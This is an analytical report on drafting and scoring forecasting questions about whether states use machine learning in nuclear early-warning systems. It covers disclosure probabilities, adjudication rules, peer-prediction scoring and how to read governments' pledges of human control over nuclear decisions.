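Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 September 2025, will Russia or Belarus detonate a nuclear device* (2024) is a good model because it settles a possible dispute over borders in advance. It covers only detonations outside the two countries' territory, which it defines by the boundaries that the international community generally recognises. An explosion in a part of Ukraine that Russia claims to have annexed would therefore count.

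### The dates

Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once it opens for forecasting, because they might alter what people have already forecast on. Faults are therefore best found before then. When Rethink Priorities and Metaculus ran a nuclear forecasting contest in 2021, they showed some questions early so that readers could point out problems. One question relied on the Federation of American Scientists' warhead estimates as of 31 December 2022, and in the comments on *Announcing the Nuclear Risk Forecasting Tournament*, the organiser conceded that the federation was extremely unlikely to update them on that day.

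It may also be unclear whether events before the opening date count. A state may have fielded learned software years earlier without telling anyone. If this is disclosed later, a question about whether the state "will have fielded" the software by 2030 resolves Yes, but one about whether it "will field" the software between 2027 and 2030 resolves No. Forecasters who read the wording differently will be forecasting different events.

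A question about a secret programme needs two dates, one by which the event must have happened and a later one by which the evidence must be public. Wehsener and colleagues set these ten years apart, in 2028 and 2038. The long gap gives evidence time to surface, but nobody learns how good the forecasts were for a decade or more. A gap of two or three years is a reasonable compromise for a state with an active press and legislature. For North Korea, the length of the gap hardly matters because little evidence is likely to come out either way.

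A deadline can also make a correct answer easy to misread. The four questions closed on 31 December 2023, the last closing date allowed in Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021), so the contest's calendar probably determined the date, rather than anything in Chinese or Russian diplomacy. In November 2024, Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The answer of No for China was correct, but anyone who took it to mean that China was unwilling to make such a statement was wrong within a year. Asking the same question with three or four deadlines would have taken little extra work and shown whether forecasters expected such a statement later or not at all.

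The word "published" also needs care in a forecasting question. Arms Control Today's *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* records that the White House sent Congress a classified National Defense Strategy in March 2022, while the Pentagon released the public Nuclear Posture Review, a component of that strategy, on 27 October. A question about whether the administration would "complete" its review by June could have been resolved as yes or no. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) notes that the public version came out in the same document as the defence strategy and a missile defence review.

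### The sources, and what to do when they disagree

If only official documents count, there will be few false Yeses, but the question will resolve No when a government adopts AI without disclosing it. Counting press reports as well will catch some of those cases but introduce some errors. Metaculus' *Question Template* calls for both primary and secondary sources, so the adjudicator has a fallback if the first source becomes unavailable.

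A writer should also specify whether the question is about what a source reports or about what is true. Unless the question's author specifies otherwise, Metaculus assumes that people want the "true answer" and treats the named source as a way of finding it. That is sensible for a question about the hottest year on record. For a question about NC3, "Will the Pentagon confirm X?" and "Is X the case?" may have different answers for decades.

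SIPRI (2026) reports that some nuclear references are vanishing from online sources, so whoever finds evidence should save a dated copy in a public archive that day. Translation is a smaller problem, but the Arms Control Association relies on unofficial machine translations for some Russian statements, so a question that depends on exact wording should specify that the original-language text prevails.

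Whether to count leaks is harder to decide. Leaked classified documents might be the only evidence that a state has put machine-learning software in its warning centre. But Metaculus tries to avoid questions that would reward illegal acts, and a question that resolves on the basis of a leak comes close to doing that, even if the reward is tiny. Counting reports by established news organisations, but not the raw documents, seems a fair compromise.

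Forecasting questions usually rely on "credible public reporting" to settle the outcome, but this fails when credible people disagree, as Shanahan did with Mishra and Reiner in September 2025. Most such disputes are about definitions, and a question can avoid them by defining the event clearly. For the rest, the question needs to state which sources take precedence.

When sources disagree, it works better to rank evidence by how specific it is than by whether it comes from a government or the press. Always favoring official statements would let any government cancel a leak with a routine denial, while always favoring press reports would let one mistaken story settle the question. A budget document that describes a trained classifier in a named radar should outrank a spokesperson's general assurance that people remain in control, since both can be true. A refusal to comment should count for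 nothing, and two newspapers that rely on the same leak should count as one source.

### The adjudicator and the default

Rethink Priorities' article also describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from animal cells. By late 2021 the two sides could not tell who had won because they had not defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". They then had to find an arbiter.

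Most questions have a designated resolver from the start. On Metaculus, only staff resolve questions, and the site normally rejects any that would take them more than about 15 minutes. That limit is fine for an election, but resolving a question about learned software in a missile-warning system could easily take a day and require some knowledge of radar. One alternative is a named outside expert, who may retire or take a government job before the question closes. Another is a small panel, which is slower but can continue if a member resigns. Whoever resolves the question should have no forecast on it.

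*Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on principles for resolving forecasts, says a question writer can either put the details in the rules at the start or state broad principles and let an adjudicator work out the details when a case arises. Detailed rules are predictable, but they fail when something unforeseen happens. Questions about AI in early warning benefit from having both detailed rules for the cases a writer can foresee and a sentence on what the question is meant to find out. Adjudicators should also publish their reasons, since a two-sentence explanation of how the fourth Metaculus question was resolved would have shown later writers which line to fix.

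The default resolution, which applies when there is no convincing evidence either way, matters more for this subject than for most, because outsiders most likely won't know at the deadline whether a state has adopted AI. Question writers usually choose between resolving No and annulling the question, and the choice can greatly change the right forecast. For example, if a state has a 30% chance of adopting by the deadline, one in three such adoptions would become public in time, and there is a 5% chance that convincing evidence will emerge that the state has not adopted, the right forecast is 10% if the default is No and about 67% if the default is to annul.

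If the question resolves No when no public evidence emerges, the right forecast is 10%, the chance of a publicly known adoption. If the question is annulled instead, only that 10% and the 5% chance of publicly known non-adoption are left, and the right forecast is 10 out of 15, or 67%. Neither is the 30% chance of adoption that the writer presumably wanted. No is the better default, provided the title makes plain that the question is about evidence. With that default, the forecast is the chance of adoption multiplied by the disclosure probability, the chance that adoption becomes publicly known in time, so a reader can at least try to work back to the chance of adoption. Under annulment, the forecast mostly reflects which kind of news gets out.

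### Questions that software writes

Drafting at this level is slow, and AI can already do a good part of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, that writes questions and later settles them. AI agents with web access proposed 14,073 rough questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and then added precise criteria. Other agents graded the questions, and the system kept only those with top marks for quality, clarity and whether an agent could settle them later. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Three agents then looked up each answer, and a different model broke ties.

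An expert forecaster checked 100 of these questions by hand. Three should have been annulled, but the system annulled only one of them. It also resolved one question Yes that should have been No and one No that should have been Yes, for four errors in all. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. With a sample of 100, the share of bad questions could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, and the error rate from 2% to 10%. Bosse and colleagues compare the 4% of bad questions with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus. That is impressive, though questions that run for eleven weeks have less time to go wrong than questions that run for years. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

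A question about NC3 mostly requires what the system did worst. Bosse and colleagues found two kinds of question hardest to settle. One needs a search inside a database, such as the US sanctions list. The other needs proof that something did not happen when the press would not have covered it anyway, such as whether the EU or Italy would publish a tender for an infrastructure project. Two of the three bad questions in the sample named sources that never published the relevant data. A direct question about learned software in a warning centre would need the same kind of proof that something did not happen, and might also name a source that never publishes the data. The system's own filter would probably have rejected it. Newer agents should be better at searching databases, but they still could not find unpublished information.

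The method is more useful for the visible events around adoption, such as tenders, budget lines and conference statements. A system like this could draft dozens of questions about them in an afternoon, and its checking agents could look for loopholes in questions that people wrote. Forecasters can also use a finding from the same work: when a large institution had announced that it intended to do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved No. This may also apply to defence ministries, which are not known for acting faster.

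### One question, line by line

Every important word in the question "Will the United States adopt AI in nuclear early warning in the next few years?" is open to dispute. One usable version follows, with example dates.

> Title: Will evidence published by the end of 2031 show that US missile-warning crews were using machine learning to classify tracks by the end of 2029?

The revised title is clumsier than the original, but it matches the criteria. Forecasters can tell from the word "evidence" that secret adoption will not count. The title also replaces "AI" with "machine learning", which an adjudicator can check.

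> The event occurs if, on at least one day up to 31 December 2029, crews on duty in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, or a system that replaces it, receive results from machine-learning software that classifies detected objects as missiles or non-missiles. Tests and exercises do not count. Software still counts if the military later withdraws it.

This wording specifies the function, the system and the stage. It also determines how the question resolves if crews use a tool for a year and then lose it. A companion question about attack assessment can use the same wording, with an estimate of whether an attack is real in place of the sorting of objects.

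> The actors that count are the US Department of Defense, under that or any other name, and the joint US-Canadian command that runs continental warning. Software that only other allies use does not count.

The clause about names is there because the department now also goes by Department of War, and a literal-minded reader could otherwise make trouble.

> The question opens on 1 February 2027. Forecasting ends on 31 December 2029, or earlier if qualifying evidence appears. Evidence counts if it is published by 31 December 2031. All times are 23:59 UTC. Use that began before the opening date also counts.

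The last sentence makes the question whether the United States has crossed the threshold at all, which is what most people asking the original question want to know. The two extra years allow time for budget documents and audits, which are slow to appear.

> This question will be settled using documents from the US executive branch or Congress, and on-the-record statements by named officials. If there are none, reports by two established news organisations with separate sources will be accepted. The evidence must identify the software as machine learning or as trained on data, and show that crews on duty used it for missile warning. A contractor's advertising is not enough.

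Three real cases test this line, and it correctly excludes them all. The commander's remark of March 2026 is about machine learning but not about missile warning. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 solicitation for a fusion tool is a request for bids, so no crew has used the tool yet. Northrop Grumman's track-classification software comes closest because it performs the right function, but the company was still developing it in 2024. If the Space Force told Congress that the Northrop software was running on the warning floor, the answer would be Yes.

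> If sources conflict, specific evidence outweighs general statements, whoever makes them. A refusal to comment does not count as a denial. If a source corrects its account before 31 December 2031, the corrected account counts.

The correction rule protects against a wrong story that everyone later disowns. A government could still pressure an official to retract a story, but under the first sentence a specific document would outweigh a retraction without details.

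> Three people with no forecast on the question, at least one of whom has worked on radar or satellite tracking, decide the outcome by majority and publish their reasons within 30 days. If these rules do not fit a case, they should ask whether learned software was affecting what warning crews saw during real operations.

That last sentence gives the panel the purpose of the question, for the case that nobody thought of.

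> If no qualifying evidence has appeared by 31 December 2031, the answer defaults to No. The adjudicators record whether they found good evidence that crews did not use such software or found nothing either way.

A question about adoption can resolve No because evidence shows that a state has not adopted AI, or because no evidence has come out either way. Both outcomes are scored the same, but forecasters should update on them differently. If a general testifies in 2030 that every classifier on the warning floor still runs on hand-written rules, they should sharply lower their estimate of American adoption. If no information has come out, they should lower it a little.

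## Allowing for secrecy

For a question that counts only public evidence, multiplying the chance of adoption by the disclosure probability gives the right forecast only if every Yes is correct. Occasionally a Yes will be a mistake, because the state adopted nothing and the adjudicators believed a report that it had. The chance of a Yes is therefore:

P(Yes) = P(adopted) × P(disclosed if adopted) + P(not adopted) × P(false report accepted)

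P(disclosed if adopted) is the disclosure probability. For example, if a state has a 50% chance of adopting, a 40% chance that its adoption would become public, and a 2% chance that adjudicators would accept a false report if it did not adopt, the chance of a Yes is 21%. Of this, 20 points come from disclosed adoption and 1 point from a false report. Reading 21% as the chance of adoption would understate it by more than half.

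### The forecasts of 2022

In September 2022, IST and Metaculus published median forecasts of 20% for the United States and 15% for China. These cover only adoption by 2028 that becomes public by 2038, so they exclude any adoption that stays secret for longer.

Yet Wehsener and colleagues report that the forecasters thought China more likely than the United States to integrate neural networks, because its government had made AI a strategic priority and it had fewer old systems in the way. One forecaster's estimates show how both views can be true. The forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adopting and a 35% chance that the adoption would become public, for a 21% chance of a Yes. The figures for China were 70% and 15%, for a 10.5% chance, so the forecaster considered China more likely to adopt but half as likely to produce a Yes.

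A median forecast of 20% could reflect an 80% chance of adoption and a 25% chance that adoption would be disclosed, or a 25% chance of adoption and an 80% chance of disclosure. A government worried about a rival's warning system would want to know which of these the forecasters had in mind, but it can't tell from the published medians.

These forecasts also reflect what people believed about AI in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) badly underestimated AI progress in a large tournament that year. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%. If the Metaculus forecasters also underestimated AI progress, their adoption estimates may have been too low. The effect is probably modest,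 since engineers could already build a neural network that removes noise from a radar signal in 2022, and the main obstacle was caution about putting one into a nuclear system.

### Updating on a No

Out of 100 worlds that match the forecaster's beliefs about the United States, the country adopts in 60, and the public learns of it in 21 of those. In the other 39 the adoption stays secret, so from outside they look the same as the 40 worlds without adoption. If false reports are ignored, a No rules out only the 21 worlds where the public learns of adoption. The country has adopted in 39 of the remaining 79, or 49%. The same calculation for China gives 59.5 of 89.5, or 66%.

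| One forecaster's view in 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of disclosure by 2038, if adopted | 35% | 15% |
| Chance that the question resolves Yes | 21% | 10.5% |
| Chance of adoption after a No | 49% | 66% |

A No after a decade would thus lower this forecaster's estimate by 11 percentage points for the United States and by less than 4 for China. If American adoption had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same No would cut the estimate from 60% to 13%. A No is 0.65 times as likely if the United States has adopted as if it has not. For China this likelihood ratio is 0.85, so a No in 2038 would be very weak evidence of Chinese restraint.

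The same gap between events and public knowledge affected other questions in the project. Forecasters gave a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 an 8% chance, but they generally thought a test was more likely than that and would probably stay secret. Some suspected that the United States and China had already fielded armed naval drones without anyone reporting it. The forecasters even argued at length over open fighting, the 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley, because public information did not establish whether China had crossed the line of actual control.

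### What the disclosure probability depends on

American secrets of this type can become public in more ways. At a 2025 conference panel with journalists present, Air Force and Space Force officers discussed how AI could support NC3, according to TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help*. By contrast, Chinese officials say that merely discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence, according to The Washington Times (2024).

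The difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because officers on a panel talk about what AI could do without disclosing what crews use. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) describe both governments as opaque about AI's role in NC3. SIPRI's February 2026 comparison of the United States, China and India relied partly on technical, media and industry reports because official positions were unclear. The 35% for the United States therefore doesn't look too low, even with a ten-year wait.

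A forecaster could build a useful base rate by listing secret military systems from past decades and checking how many became public within ten years. The list would omit systems that are still secret, so the rate would be too high by an unknown amount and would be better used as an upper bound.

### False reports

Adjudicators will seldom accept a false report, but the last term in the formula still matters when true disclosures are even rarer. For example, if a state has a 10% chance of adopting AI, a 10% chance of disclosing it if it does, and a 2% chance that adjudicators accept a false report if it doesn't, the chance of a correct Yes is 1% and the chance of a mistaken one is 1.8%. Nearly two-thirds of the Yeses on questions like this would be wrong.

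Governments and companies both have reasons to exaggerate on this subject. Governments may bluff to frighten an opponent, and North Korea is an obvious candidate because outsiders can check so little of what it says. Companies have a commercial motive. At a February 2025 workshop on AI and NC3, participants with government experience described military technology start-ups with high market values but little product to show, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Such firms will be tempted to describe a demonstration as a deployment.

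Rivals also exaggerate each other's use of AI. The workshop's participants feared that states would assume the worst, including that an adversary had connected automated launch to its early warning. The Washington Times reported concern that China might be considering a system that could fire missiles if a first strike killed its leaders. It also reported that US officials did not know how China's missile force would use AI in a crisis. The article honestly presents the Chinese system as a worry, but if another outlet repeated the claim without the "might", it would look like a report of adoption.

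A question can wrongly resolve Yes even when the people involved are careful and don't mean to exaggerate. The workshop report's summary of findings says that AI is already integrated into parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Several pages later, the report explains that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning rule-based software, and is only "likely exploring" machine learning. An adjudicator who read only the summary could wrongly resolve a question about machine learning as Yes and cite a respected source for it. Requiring the evidence to identify the technique helps only if someone reads the whole document.

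### Waiting longer, or asking about something visible

The simplest remedy is a longer disclosure window. If a secret American adoption has the same chance of coming out every year, a 35% chance over ten years means about 4% a year, and a two-year window would catch only about 8% of adoptions. With a 60% chance of adoption, the chance of a Yes falls from 21% with a ten-year window to 5% with a two-year one. The two-year figure is probably too low, because budget documents and audits tend to appear in the first few years, but a short window clearly misses a lot.

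Long windows make feedback slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and three years later only 38 had known outcomes. The next batch resolves in 2030. By the time a ten-year window closes, the decisions the forecast could have informed are long past.

Asking about a public proxy gives an answer much sooner. In the earlier illustration, 60% of adopting states and 20% of other states published a contract for missile-tracking software. These rates replace the disclosure and false-report rates in the formula. Starting from a 60% chance of adoption, a published contract would raise the estimate to 82%, and the absence of one would lower it to 43%. Averaged over both answers, the contract question removes about 16% of the expected squared error in the adoption estimate, nearly as much as the 18% removed by the direct question, which takes ten years to answer.

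That comparison favors proxies because it assumes the 60% and 20% rates are known. In practice they are guesses, and they differ between states because a missing contract means much less in a country that publishes few contracts. A proxy can also lose its value once it becomes well known, if defence ministries start keeping such contracts secret.

### Asking experts for a verdict

A question can also resolve on the judgment of a named expert or panel. The 2022 tournament includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. For the Chinese nuclear test question, IST and Metaculus relied on the Arms Control Association's tally of tests, and Metaculus kept the right to overrule the tally if the association used different criteria.

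The experts can give a probability instead of a verdict, which suits secret programmes better. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small experiment in which forecasters predicted what a researcher named Elizabeth would believe about a claim after about 45 minutes of research. Their pay depended on how far they beat the group's combined forecast. Similarly, three specialists could study all the public evidence in 2032 and estimate the probability that American early-warning crews were using machine learning by the end of 2029. If their average were 70%, a forecaster would receive 70% of the score for a Yes plus 30% of the score for a No. This method would give an answer for every state, even where no document has become public.

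But the panel would see only what had leaked, so forecasters would be predicting expert opinion. If the experts share a mistake, forecasters who make the same mistake will score better. Specialists who have held security clearances may know the truth but are not free to reveal it, and even their probabilities could count as a leak. The choice of panel would matter too, given how differently Shanahan and Mishra and Reiner described the same facts.

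### Splitting the question

Forecasters can also estimate adoption and disclosure separately, as the forecaster quoted by Wehsener and colleagues did. This takes little extra effort and gives readers the adoption estimate they want. It also reveals disagreements that a combined figure can hide, since two people who both say 20% may have very different views on whether the state will adopt.

The drawback is that nobody can score the parts properly. For a question such as "If China adopts by 2028, will this be public by 2038?", the only adoptions anyone knows about in 2038 will be the public ones, so every case that could be settled on time would resolve Yes, whatever the real disclosure rate. Only an adoption revealed after 2038, perhaps in the 2040s, could produce a No. The separate estimates are best published next to a forecast on the combined question, which can be scored. If a forecaster's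 separate estimates don't multiply to roughly their combined forecast, the forecaster has made a mistake.

### Scoring without an answer

Researchers have designed several ways to score forecasters when nobody ever learns the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and honestly does best by doing the same, because the two teams are most likely to agree on the truth.

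They tested this in two studies. In one, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had prizes drawn by lot. On the main measure, the matching group was as accurate as the accuracy group, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

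The other study is closer to the NC3 case because most of its questions had no knowable answer. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. Although the teams did not communicate, they ranked the policies in much the same order (rank correlation 0.83). This agreement showed that they reasoned alike, but their combined forecast for total deaths in 2020, which could be checked, was 280,000, while the official count was about 379,000. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

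Private information is a worse problem for this subject. A forecaster who has read an obscure article in a foreign language gains nothing from using it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team will usually find it, since 50 people who each have a 10% chance of finding it will all miss it only 0.5% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, which seems more realistic for a procurement notice on a Chinese military website, they will all miss it about 60% of the time. The method would then discourage forecasters from using the evidence they most need.

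In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) have forecasters report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. The market can stop at random after any report. The last forecast then serves as the outcome for scoring the earlier ones, except that the final few forecasters receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and each has a separate piece of evidence. The second condition fails badly for NC3, where most analysts have read the same few reports. *Self-resolving information markets* found in a laboratory experiment that traders could behave much as they do in ordinary markets, but this doesn't show that the price would be right about a secret.

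Surrogate scoring best fits the formula at the start of this section. It scores forecasters against a public outcome that is sometimes wrong, then corrects for the errors. *Replication Markets* (2020) explains that if the error rates are known, the corrected score equals, on average, the score the forecaster would have received against the truth. Here the error rates are the chance that an adoption stays secret and the chance that adjudicators accept a false report.

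If an adoption has a 35% chance of being disclosed and there are no false reports, a forecaster who gave adoption a 60% probability would score 0.36 after a No and about −0.21 after a Yes, where lower is better. The low score after a Yes makes up for the adoptions that nobody discovers. If the state did adopt, the average score is 0.35 × −0.21 + 0.65 × 0.36, or about 0.16, the same as the squared error of a 60% forecast when the true answer is yes.

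The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the organisers assume that a state would disclose adoption with 35% probability when the true figure is 15%, and that the state has a 70% chance of adopting. A forecast of 30% would then have the best expected score, so people who correctly forecast 70% would be expected to score worse. In practice, researchers estimate the error rates from the pattern of everyone's forecasts. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) found that, on data from a forecasting competition, this approach ranked forecasts much as the true outcomes did. But if all the forecasters underrate a government's secrecy, their forecasts won't reveal the mistake.

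Comparing forecasters with each other is more useful for deciding whom to ask. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck using outcomes alone, and nobody will have 100 resolved questions about nuclear warning systems. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found, among 894 people, that scoring forecasters against the crowd identified skill more efficiently than scoring them against outcomes. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used similar scores to pick the best forecasters before any question had resolved, and averaging only those people's forecasts improved accuracy across 14 datasets.

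Other results are less encouraging. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, had 891 online workers forecast 18 questions for a week. Daily payments for agreeing with others in informative ways led them to update their forecasts more often but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, so finding the best forecasters may not settle the disagreements that matter most.

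All these tests of accuracy used questions with answers that nobody was trying to hide and that eventually became public. A government that conceals a system misleads every forecaster in the same direction, so agreement among them doesn't protect against this error. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and that seems the right role for them here. A forecasting project could use them to choose its forecasters, and measure accuracy on questions about contracts, budgets and public statements that will have answers within a year or two.

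## Reading official statements on human control

Public statements are among the easiest indicators to collect, and promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons attract the most attention. The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, lists such a statement from every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea.

For early warning, the important thing is how much of the process a promise of human control covers. Some promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the steps that inform it, including detecting, classifying and assessing an attack.

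| Statement | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision, not informing it |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general, with no mention of nuclear decisions or warning |
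| India's statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions only |
| Pakistan's comment to the United Nations on military AI | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision only |
| US report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
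| French report to the same conference | refers back to France's 2022 promise on "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Informing the decision and carrying it out |

Only the American and French reports cover early warning. Pakistan also endorsed a 2024 summit text that used the broader wording, but its UN comment only supports a principle and urges others to adopt it. India's phrase could include decisions to disperse weapons or raise the alert level, but not the information used to make them. The wording of India's statement is less surprising than the fact that India made one, because in the same month *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) described Indian envoys as reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, let alone make commitments.

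The American wording has also changed since 2022. The 2026 report leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to". The new version could be stricter, because it no longer exempts actions that someone considers non-critical, or looser, because one officer at the end of an automated process might satisfy it. An editor may also have cut the phrase just to shorten the sentence.

### What a pledge shows

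Suppose software trained on past launches cleans the satellite signal, classifies the track and shows the president a 97% probability of attack, and the president then decides how to respond. This arrangement is consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed and with the Indian and Pakistani statements. If an officer reviews the figure before the president sees it, it is probably consistent with the American and French reports too.

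The 2022 US promise probably allows learned filters that discard signals without asking anyone. On a strict reading, discarding a signal this way is an "action critical to informing" the president, but conventional filters do it too, and the United States evidently did not think the promise required switching them off. The broad wording does seem to rule out assessments that reach the president without any officer having looked at them, and software that acts unless someone stops it. Even in these cases, automation bias may lead officers to defer to the software, so that the rule is followed only formally.

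A state can therefore keep all these promises and still adopt AI in early warning. If, for illustration, 95% of adopting states and 90% of the others would make such a promise, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a promise raises a 40% estimate of adoption to 41%. The actual ratio might also be slightly above 1, because a government with no plans for AI in its nuclear forces has less need to reassure anyone.

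Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said much the same about the agreement with China. According to The Edge Singapore, he told reporters that it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, so both leaders had ruled out something that apparently neither was planning to do.

### The case for taking pledges seriously

The usual reply is that officials choose these words carefully. Several ministries have to agree on the text, and one that wanted to keep an option open would object, so the sentence is some evidence of restraint inside the government. Publishing it also makes it harder for later governments to break the promise.

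China's behaviour in 2024 seems to support the argument about restraint. In September it declined to sign the summit text that Pakistan endorsed, which covered "all actions" that inform a nuclear decision, and two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording. Beijing may have wanted to remain free to use AI in early warning, though it may instead have been objecting to the forum, since Saalman notes that China has generally withheld support from Western-led forums on military AI. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), suggested something much worse than either explanation.

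The United States has made the broad promise several times, and it has published more evidence of AI work on missile tracking than any other nuclear-armed state. This gives no support to the argument that broad promises reflect restraint, since states that made them should then be slower to adopt AI. It doesn't prove that the promise is empty either, because the United States is also the most open of these states.

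The argument that pledges bind later governments is stronger, at least in the United States. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, repeated the Biden administration's 2022 sentence word for word in testimony to Congress in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump took office. The Trump administration made a similar promise in its 2026 report. Repealing Section 1638 would take an act of Congress, although its sentence on human action is a statement of policy and uses "should".

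A year after Xi's meeting with Biden, China's white paper referred only to "relevant weapons systems", but that wording does not withdraw what Xi affirmed. Chinese officials probably reused an approved sentence, since China had used almost the same phrase in a 2021 position paper at the United Nations and was writing about military AI in general in 2025. Saalman takes the wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change, but reuse seems the more likely explanation.

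Pledges can also help by calming rivals. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the 2024 statement with reducing concern that major nuclear powers might automate launches. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call such agreements "modest progress" and a valuable first step. That seems fair, and Xi's words should somewhat lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that China will automate its launch decision.

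None of this applies to early warning. The nonprofit NTI (2025) reports concern among its advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. If states published such safeguards, such as a rule that crews must always be able to see the unfiltered radar signal, the promise would be much more informative, because a state that planned to remove that signal would be reluctant to make it.

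### Statements that carry information

The more informative statements are mostly duller than pledges, and officials often make them while asking for money.

In his testimony, Cotton repeated the pledge, but he also said that his command needed data scientists with AI expertise and that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". A commander with no plans for AI would have little reason to say this to a committee that could ask about progress the next year. This is still only moderate evidence, because commanders like to sound modern, and Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their example of continuing progress is cybersecurity for NC3, which this report does not count as adoption.

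Changes in commanders' wording over time can be more informative than any one speech. In 2025 Cotton said that the command "will use" AI, and by March 2026 its commander was calling AI "integral" to the mission. The shift from future to present tense is evidence that the command has made progress in adopting AI, but not that it has done so in the warning centres.

Dropped wording in official documents can also be evidence. If a new US posture review promised human control over the decision but no longer over the steps that inform it, the change might have been meant to leave room for more automated warning. But writers drop sentences for many other reasons, so the omission probably justifies a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.5 (illustrative).

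The United States has not published a new nuclear posture document that could be checked for such a change. On 17 March 2026, Assistant Secretary of Defense Robert Kadlec told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a full posture review (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, has called it "not designed to be a public-facing review", according to a Joe Cirincione article reposted in nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026). The review was still under way in early October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

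Officials' public statements have been about weapons and targets. At a conference in Omaha on 5 August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands Strategic Command, said the review would favour more limited nuclear options for regional wars. Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that they also confirmed declaratory policy would not change. Declaratory policy usually means what a government says about when it might use nuclear weapons, so their confirmation doesn't guarantee that the wording on human control will be kept.

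The missing document is poor evidence about AI, because the Pentagon is keeping the whole review secret. Its absence does lower the disclosure probability, because such documents were one place where the United States explained its policy. France is also disclosing less, though on a different subject. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would "no longer release figures on our nuclear arsenal", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

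China's government says in its white paper, in a passage on nuclear forces, that it is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control". This statement matters more for forecasting AI adoption than the paper's sentence on human control, because new warning systems give engineers more places to put machine-learning software than old ones do. But satellites and radars had already shown that China was building such systems, so a forecaster who has taken them into account should not treat the statement as further evidence.

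### Coding a statement

Reading statements one at a time invites a forecaster to see whatever the last headline suggested. It is better to record the same five things about each statement before deciding what it is worth:

- **Speaker:** who made the statement, and where.
- **Authority:** whether that person or body would know about the system or could commit the government, and whether a false statement would have consequences.
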